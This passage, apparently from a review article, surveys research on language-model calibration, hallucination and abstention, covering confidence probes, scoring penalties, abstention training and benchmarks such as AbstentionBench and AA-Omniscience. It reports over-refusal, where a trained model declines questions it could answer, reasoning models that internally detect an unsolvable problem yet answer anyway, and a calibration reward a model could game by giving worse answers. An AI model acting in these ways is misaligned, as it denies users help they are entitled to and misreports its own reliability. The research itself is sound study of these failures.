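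Finlay and colleagues treat SimpleQA separately because it is a more extreme shift. Accuracy was only about 5% with every method, so the measurements depend on a small number of correct answers. The models were still far too confident after training. If the smaller model's stated confidence had been 5% on every question, its Brier score would have been about 0.05 instead of 0.163.

These results don't contradict those of Yax and colleagues. When a model is competent in a subject, its consistent answers are mostly right, so a score that follows consistency would also have a good AUROC on new questions. To tell the two explanations apart, we would have to check whether the model lowers its confidence in repeated errors, which neither ECE nor AUROC separates from occasional ones. Written reasoning might help the model find some of these repeated errors. On the unfamiliar datasets, the smaller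 model raised its confidence by an average of 5 points between the first number and the second when its answer was right, and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong, so the reasoning added some information.

### What models encode but don't state

Cacioli's probe was much better than the same model's stated confidence, which suggests that the model contains information about its own errors that is missing from its stated confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied this gap in three families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times and trained one linear probe to predict the share of right answers and a second to predict the model's stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy when they grouped questions with similar scores,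 although the prompt never mentioned confidence.

Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so one can compare the two probes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so moving the activations along the direction that predicts accuracy barely moves them along the direction that predicts stated confidence.

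The relation also depended on the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar computed each direction as the difference between average activations, such as those for high and low stated confidence. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions reached +0.26 when the model rated its chances without solving the problem, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination. Systems that ask for an answer and a percentage together may have the same problem, though Finlay and colleagues' models did this and became better calibrated with training.

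Miao and Ungar changed the stated confidence directly by adding a multiple of the confidence direction to the activations. In Mistral-7B, this moved the average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. They then built a system that reads the accuracy signal and pushes the stated confidence towards it, and report that this improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7. A confidence direction computed from mathematics problems also changed the stated confidence on trivia and exam questions. Abstention after a shift, however, requires the accuracy signal to transfer, and Yax and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that it does so fully.

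Training can bring the stated number closer to the internal signal. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a model a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer with stated confidence p, and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

which is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. On factual questions, the expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell to 0.166. It would have been 0.230 if the model had stated its average accuracy every time, so the improvement was not just a general lowering of confidence. The researchers compared activations before and after training and concluded that training had mostly sharpened a signal that was already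 there.

### Familiar names and the decision to answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a circuit study by Anthropic, shows how a model can act on a signal of this kind without stating a number. It traces which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another, where a feature is a pattern of activation that researchers can associate with a concept. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when the model responds to a user, and features that recognise a familiar person or thing suppress it. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name switches off the default and the model answers basketball. When it is asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, nothing suppresses the default and the model declines to answer.

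The researchers tested this explanation by artificially activating the features for a known answer, and the model then answered that Michael Batkin played chess. The circuit can also fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a well-known paper that he did not write. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model lacked the answer.

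This evidence comes from a small number of prompts in one model. If the mechanism is common, models should decline to answer most readily when a question contains an unfamiliar name, and be least reliable when asked for an unfamiliar fact about a familiar name.

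## Why language models guess, and how they are trained to hold back

A language model can contain a fairly good signal of its own errors and still answer every question if its developers reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers do reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds experiments. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the preprint. They attribute hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods, to two stages of development. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, leaves it with errors on some kinds of fact. The tests that developers then use to compare models do not reward it for admitting doubt.

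### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur throughout its training text. But no pattern connects people with their birthdays, so a model can know a birthday only if the text mentions it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) links the error rate on such facts to the share of them that occur exactly once in the training data. Later papers call this share the singleton rate.

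Suppose the training data contain ten statements of birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two are each about someone mentioned nowhere else. The singleton rate is therefore 20%. By an estimate due to Alan Turing, this is also roughly the chance that the next such statement would be about someone new. A pretrained model imitates its training text, so it will state birthdays of unmentioned people about as often as further text would, and it has to guess the dates. It will get about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything in its training data is true. Country capitals appear many times in training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

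Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. The bound is nearly tight, because they also describe an algorithm with a δ of zero whose error rate would be at most 20.1%.

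The term δ measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model gives to its likelier responses with how often those responses occur in the training distribution. It does not depend on the confidence the model states. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by rescaling those probabilities. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large if the training text usually gives an answer. A model can therefore avoid these errors only by departing from the text it learned to imitate, and later training can teach it to do so.

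The proof treats a language model as a classifier that accepts a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, minus δ and a term that is small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. Anything that makes classification hard, including distribution shift, therefore also makes a language model produce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may answer incorrectly when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the question is unlikely to appear in that form in the training data. Their theorem assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training examples, and they expect more errors when they don't.

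The singleton rate doesn't explain every falsehood. Models often invent references to publications, although most publications appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Poor models also miscount letters. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" across ten attempts, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, counted letters reliably. In cases like these, a better model removes the error and makes abstention unnecessary.

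### Why the usual tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability q of being right, answering earns q points on average and abstaining earns none. Even guessing a birthday, with one chance in 365, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine score this way. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users on a ten-point scale, but its instructions may place an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with factual errors.

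These scores matter because developers use them to choose training data, methods and finished models. The table gives a 2025 example from SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions mentioned earlier. Its figures come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the argument, and from the researchers' own run. The last column is derived from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Error rate among answers |
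|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (OpenAI's figures) | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI's figures) | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini (researchers' run) | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| o4-mini (researchers' run) | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it makes about three times as many errors as the newer model. But the newer model is hardly cautious, since it declines more than half of the questions and still gets most of the rest wrong.

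### Penalties and open rubrics

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting L points for each error. Answering then earns

q − (1 − q) L

on average, which is above zero only if q is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, one sets L / (1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The preprint has a misprint that gives this penalty as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds. The usual scoring does not penalize wrong answers, so its threshold is zero. This is Chow's rule with a loss of 1 − t for abstaining.

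Penalties for errors are an old idea, but tests have usually applied them without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which state the scoring in the prompt. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The researchers want existing benchmarks to adopt this format, because developers give little attention to separate hallucination tests.

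When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered 98.5% of the SimpleQA questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above the 20.2% of o4-mini. Compared with its earlier run, it answered an extra 61.7% of the questions, but its right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its answers to the other questions stayed much the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined and about 43% of those it had answered. Its abstentions therefore separated the questions it was less likely to get right from the rest quite well, but its threshold for answering was low.

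In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four larger models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple safeguard. Under the safeguard, the model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each table cell gives the average score without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring not stated, penalty 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty 1 |
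|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the first two columns show that the safeguard cut GPT-5's errors from 44% of questions to 14%. It also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With stated scoring, the safeguard improved every score. In the column with stated scoring and no penalty, however, the safeguard was a different procedure that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained, so the improvement there shows only that a second attempt helps.

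Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues also found that a higher stated threshold led to more abstentions in all cases but one. But the models still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong, although answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence under the stated penalty.

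### Whether hallucination is avoidable

Kalai and colleagues dispute the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, arguing that this is true only of base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. To prove that a system can avoid it, they describe one with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It answers questions such as the chemical symbol for gold and sums such as 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

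The example proves that a system without hallucinations can exist, but that system can look up whether a question is in its database, so it never has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. A language model is useful because it can answer questions that nobody listed in advance, and it has no such lookup for those. To abstain on the right questions, it needs an accurate estimate of its chance of answering each one correctly.

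The argument about penalties depends on the same ability. It shows which response is best given the model's confidence, even if that confidence is inaccurate. Suppose a model is 90% confident about questions in a new subject but gets only half of them right. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, its confidence implies an average gain of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points per answer, but it actually loses an average of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1 point. Better incentives can make a model act on its confidence, but they don't help when that confidence stays too high after a shift.

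The *Nature* experiment suggests how large this problem can be. The first two columns of the table imply that about 13% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers that passed the agreement check were wrong, compared with 25% for GPT-5, 29% for Grok 4 and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. The model made most of these errors twice, and no penalty would lead it to withhold them if agreement were its only evidence. A model trained on labelled examples can learn to doubt some of its consistent answers, but Yax and colleagues found that such predictors go back to relying on consistency when questions are unlike the training examples.

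So the claim is correct about what is possible, but it holds for language models only to the extent that their confidence remains informative on new questions.

### Fine-tuning on refusals

Developers can teach a model to abstain by showing it examples. In R-Tuning, described by Zhang and colleagues, developers first ask the model a set of training questions and find those beyond its knowledge. They label these "I don't know" and fine-tune the model on the resulting data.

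The labels describe the model as it was when the developers asked the questions. If later training teaches it new facts, some labels will train it to decline questions it can now answer, so developers have to collect them again. The labels also cover only the questions on the list. When users ask about something else, it matters whether the model has learned to recognise gaps in its knowledge or just to decline questions that look like the ones marked "I don't know".

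### Rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning avoids the fixed labels by scoring answers that the model produces during training. A method called TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This is the scoring with a penalty of 1, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. If the reward for abstaining is r instead of 0, answering is better when

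q − (1 − q) > r, or q > (1 + r) / 2

A reward of 0.5 for abstaining should therefore raise the threshold to 75%, and a reward of −0.5 should lower it to 25%. Zhang and colleagues trained models with all three rewards and found little difference in how often they answered. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen3-8B answered 76.7% of questions with a reward of 0.5, 78.1% with the middle reward and 79.1% with a reward of −0.5. Coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The models evidently did not learn to compare an estimate of their own accuracy with a threshold set by the reward. To explain this, Zhang and colleagues cite Che and colleagues, who argue that the training signal fades once a model has learned to abstain.

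### Rewards for calibration

Another approach leaves the threshold to the operator and trains the model to state an accurate confidence p with each answer. Damani and colleagues' *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) belongs to this line of work. A calibration reward can take the form

reward = y − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the reward that Guo, Gu and colleagues used, written as a single formula, so the model again does best by setting p equal to q, its true chance of being right.

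Without the first term, a model could improve its calibration by giving worse answers. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance. With only the squared penalty and an honest p, the expected reward is −q(1 − q), which is −0.24 for the better answer and −0.21 for the worse one. A model could even get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was false and stating zero confidence in it. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that a model that is always wrong can have zero calibration error. With the first term included, the expected reward is q², or 0.36 for the better answer and 0.09 for the worse one, so a model that reports its confidence honestly no longer gains by giving the worse answer.

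Calibration learned this way can carry over to other tasks. In Finlay and colleagues' models, it carried over from mathematics to science and trivia questions, but the models did not always get better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards right answers and treats everything else as a failure, so it gives models the same incentive to guess as the usual tests do. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated but became much less so after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues measured discrimination rather than calibration. When they trained three models with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points on every dataset. The effect on AUROC was mostly modest for the two Qwen models. For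 Llama-3.1-8B, however, scores based on token probabilities or sampled answers often became much worse at separating errors from right answers.

### What abstention training improves

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the gain from abstention training comes from better answers and how much from better choices of what to withhold. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with three abstention methods and tested them on factual questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, which the models had to answer from memory. For each trained model, the researchers added an external confidence threshold to the starting model and adjusted it until both models answered the same share of questions.

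At coverage c, the error rate among the answers is exactly

r = r₀ / c − A − D (1 − c) / c

Here r₀ is the starting model's error rate without abstention. D is the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong, and measures how well the method chooses when to abstain. A is the number of wrong answers that became right minus the number of right answers that became wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered.

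Suppose the starting model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 200 answers, of which 160 are wrong. Then D is 0.8, A is 0, and the error rate is 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 30%. A model trained to abstain might choose which 200 questions to skip equally well, but also turn a net 40 wrong answers into right ones. Then A is 40 / 800 = 0.05, and the error rate is 25%. Reporting only the two error rates would make the trained model look better at abstaining.

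This is close to what happened with TruthRL. It seemed much better at choosing what to withhold than a crude threshold on token probabilities, with a D of 84.3% against 59.5%, but that advantage disappeared when the comparison was with a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL still had the lower average error rate, 26.9% against 31.3%, but A averaged 5.1 percentage points, which more than accounts for the 4.4-point difference.

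The researchers then trained the starting models only for accuracy and put a threshold on the output of a probe. The table compares average error rates at the coverage each abstention method produced.

| Abstention method | Error rate of the method | Starting model with a threshold on semantic entropy | Model trained for accuracy, with a threshold on a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
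| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO, a reinforcement-learning method with rewards that change during training, did worse than a threshold on the untrained model. TruthRL was more competitive. Across its three abstention rewards, the model trained for accuracy had fewer errors in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. All of that lead came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three. On the other two models, TruthRL was slightly ahead on average.

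A fall in hallucinations after abstention training is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to recognize what it doesn't know. Some or all of the fall may come from greater accuracy, which abstention was supposed to make less necessary. Developers can move the decision to abstain to a separate component, but that decision still depends on the model, so the researchers had to refit the probe after accuracy training. In 8 of 36 configurations, the overall trade-off between errors and coverage did not improve even though accuracy did. The study covers only small models and short factual questions, and Zhang and colleagues leave larger models, models that search for information, and agents to later work.

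### Over-refusal

A model can also decline too often. Declining is a mistake if the answer's chance of being right is above the threshold that suits the user. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, declining a question that the model would answer correctly 95% of the time gives up an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points. This is close to the average loss of 1 point from answering when the model has a 50% chance of being right.

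Common measures can hide this failure. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, so a refusal scores as well as a right answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can therefore lower its rate by withholding answers at random. Accuracy has the opposite bias because it counts a refusal as an error.

Their results for UCPO show both failures. On Natural Questions, the Qwen3-8B model trained with UCPO answered only 17.4% of questions and got about 11% of all questions right. The starting model, with a threshold set so that it answered half of the questions, got about 30% of all questions right. Training had led the model to decline many questions it could have answered correctly. On PopQA, the same trained model answered 41.2% of questions and got 71.6% of those answers wrong, compared with 51.6% for the starting model when it answered the same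 share. The trained model answered too few questions on Natural Questions, where its answers were more accurate, and too many on PopQA, so making it more or less cautious overall would have corrected one failure and worsened the other.

Over-refusal is also hard to undo when it is built into the model. An external threshold can make such a model decline more questions, but it can't recover answers that the model no longer gives. Zhang and colleagues report that asking a trained model to change how often it answers is still unreliable, although the larger models in the *Nature* experiment did adjust to a stated penalty. If a shift leaves a model refusing questions it could answer, its operator may have to retrain it. With an external threshold, the operator could instead check a sample of the withheld answers and then lower the threshold.

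## Whether language models recognise novel and unanswerable problems

People most need a language model to abstain when a problem is unlike those in its training data, but they usually can't identify such problems because developers seldom publish that data. Researchers therefore test models on questions that are unusual in some way they can control. The questions may be harder than the ones models already answer, concern events after the training data ends or things the researchers made up, or have no known answer.

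Difficulty and distribution shift are different. Multiplying two 30-digit numbers is hard for a language model even though its training text contains a lot of arithmetic. Who won last week's cup final is an easy question, but the answer can't be in the training data of a model trained last year. Developers can prepare for hard questions of a familiar kind by collecting labelled examples and using them to set a confidence threshold for abstaining, but they can't collect such examples for events that haven't happened yet. Questions about invented things are closest to semantic shift, since any answer that treats the thing as real is wrong.

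### Confidence on questions chosen to defeat models

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributing experts, describes Humanity's Last Exam. The exam has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The questions are difficult, but experts already know a short answer to each, so none is an open problem. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and it went to human reviewers only if the models failed. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this check.

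Models state a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. The exam's developers report a root-mean-square calibration error. This measure groups answers by confidence, as ECE does, but squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 89 points, so it was confident in nearly all its answers.

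Contributors selected questions that models got wrong, which exaggerates this overconfidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If contributors keep only the 200 it got wrong, the model looks overconfident by 80 points on those. The selection distorts results less for later models, which weren't used to choose the questions, although they may repeat some of the older models' mistakes.

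Calibration error on the exam has fallen since then, partly because accuracy has risen. A model that always claimed 100% confidence would have an error of about 100 minus its percentage accuracy, so its error would shrink as it became more accurate. The table compares each model's error with the error it would have if it were always certain. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are Scale AI's from February 2026, which the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces. The others come from the exam's developers.

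| Company | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 95.4 | 92% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78.4 | 92% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54.1 | 92% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97.3 | 91% |
| OpenAI | o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92.0 | 90% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 74.7 | 67% |
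| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68.4 | 72% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 95.9 | 88% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75 | 92.2 | 81% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 65.6 | 70% |

Google's three models had the same ratio, so greater accuracy explains all of the fall in their calibration error. Calibration error in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fell by more than accuracy alone would explain, and most of OpenAI's improvement came between o1 and GPT-5.

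The newest results are just as uneven. In autumn 2026, the leading entry in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranking had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points, which is 86% of the error it would have had by always claiming certainty. Two other entries had accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. Always claiming certainty would have raised the second entry's error only slightly, to about 54 points.

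Even a calibration error of 20 points doesn't show that a model could abstain on the right questions, because good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. Scale Labs publishes accuracy and calibration error but no measure of discrimination.

Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the figures, because a model that confidently gives the true answer is marked wrong and looks overconfident. According to the Wikipedia article, a 2025 FutureHouse investigation suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated this finding. But chemistry, biology and medicine together make up only 18% of the questions, so these mistakes would affect roughly 5% of the exam and can't explain gaps of 50 points.

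### The hard–easy effect

If accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder, a model will be most overconfident on the questions it answers least accurately. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) reports this pattern in a preregistered study of 11 models and six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have known of the same effect in people since the 1970s.

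These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability. As the margin widened from one year to 20, the actual probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%, but the models' average confidence rose only from 34.2% to 80.5%.

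The researchers measured each model's sensitivity by the slope of its overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls in step with rising difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. Its average confidence was about 80%, so an operator who accepted guesses with at least 75% confidence would have let through hard and easy ones alike. The average slope was 0.732 for the six models without special training in reasoning and 0.168 for the five reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest slope, 0.053.

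The reasoning models' success is encouraging, but difficulty is unusually easy to see in LifeEval. A margin of one year is obviously stricter than a margin of 20, whereas a question on an unfamiliar subject may look no harder than one on a familiar subject. Life tables are also public and may well be in the training data. The study therefore shows that some models can judge difficulty within a familiar kind of problem. It also leaves out the responses closest to abstention, 54 in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe", because the researchers had no rule for scoring them.

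### Questions that nobody could answer as asked

Some questions have no right answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) brings together 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total, along with answerable ones for comparison. The unanswerable questions cover six situations: nobody knows the answer, the question assumes something false, the answer may have changed since training, the answer depends on personal opinion, a necessary fact is missing, or the user's intention is unclear.

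Most of these questions are not novel. The question about the dog is a very common kind, and the model only has to detect that it is incomplete. The questions about recent changes are the exception, because they test a shift over time.

Kirichenko and colleagues measured recall, which is how often a model abstains on questions that call for abstention. A smaller language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The 20 models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, abstained on almost every question in one set of well-known unknowns but on almost none of the defective questions in a medical set. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on recall on average. On questions whose answers had changed since training, the more accurate models tended to abstain less.

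To isolate the effect of training for reasoning, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from. DeepSeek R1 Distill was trained from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen2.5 32B. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the researchers had made questions unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question. The models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem. Allowing s1.1 up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512 made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

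The models sometimes detected the problem, since their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 study of reasoning models and unanswerable mathematics problems, also concludes that the models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but their answers do not indicate this. Miao and Ungar found a similar gap between a model's internal signal of accuracy and its stated confidence.

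Rewarding models for correct answers plausibly makes them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages, which trained the model on example responses and human preferences, and got worse in the last, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. An instruction describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision, so some of the failure comes from default behaviour. The researchers doubt that such an instruction improves how models reason about uncertainty.

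### Unsolvable exercises and unsolved problems

A careful reader can tell from the wording of a mathematics exercise that a number is missing. But an open conjecture can be stated completely, so the reader can't tell from the wording that nobody has found a proof.

A model may recognise a famous conjecture as open because its training text says so, which may also explain the near-perfect results on well-known unknowns. Recalling a documented fact does not help with a new lemma or an obscure problem whose status nobody has written down. For these problems, the model has to find the gap in its own attempted proof.

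Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a model declined a defective question, which doesn't measure this ability. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't measure it either, although 41% of its questions are mathematical. Its graders compare a short final answer with the key, and a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The exam's developers encouraged contributors to change questions when this happened.

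A model's confidence can therefore be accurate for its answers but not for its proofs. Suppose a model gets the right final answer to 60% of problems but gives a valid argument for only 30%. A stated confidence of 60% would be calibrated for the answers but 30 points too high for the proofs. Anyone relying on a model's claim to have solved an open problem needs evidence of how reliable its proofs are, or an independent check of the argument.

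### A test that penalises wrong answers

A test whose questions have known answers can measure both what a model knows and whether it abstains when it does not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind, with 6,000 questions generated by an automated system on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The questions mainly test specialist knowledge, and almost none depend on recent events, since fewer than 2% became answerable as late as 2025.

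If c answers are correct, p partly correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains a times, then

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index uses the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues' argument, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly.

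A more accurate model can have a much higher hallucination rate. GPT-5 in its high setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so out of 1,000 questions it got 390 right and answered 494 of the other 610 wrongly, for an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 160 right, but it answered only 218 (26%) of the other 840 wrongly, for an index of about −6. The table adds Claude 4.1 Opus, which had the highest index at the time. Its hallucination rate is calculated from its accuracy and index. The last column leaves out abstentions and partly correct answers.

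| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | 58% |

The last column is close to selective risk, and by that measure Claude 4.5 Haiku was slightly worse than GPT-5 despite its much lower hallucination rate. It abstained far more often but also answered fewer questions correctly, so the answers it did give were no more reliable. The index also has a weakness, because a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models tested.

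The benefit of abstention is easier to see when two models are correct equally often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the things in the test correctly. Llama abstained on 31.2% and was wrong on 30.0%, while Gemma abstained on only 2.5% and was wrong on 58.7%. Models can also abstain too often, as GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did when they each declined about half of the questions.

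Newer models do much better. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with a net score of 54, calculated as in the old index, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it gets about 22% of all questions wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which implies that it gets about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong.

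The more accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, again has the higher hallucination rate, but this time the more cautious model, Gemini 4 Carbon, also gives more reliable answers. Again excluding partly correct answers, about 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers are wrong, compared with 24% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of all, 4%, but it must get fewer than half of the questions right, because otherwise its net score would be among the top three.

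### Invented names

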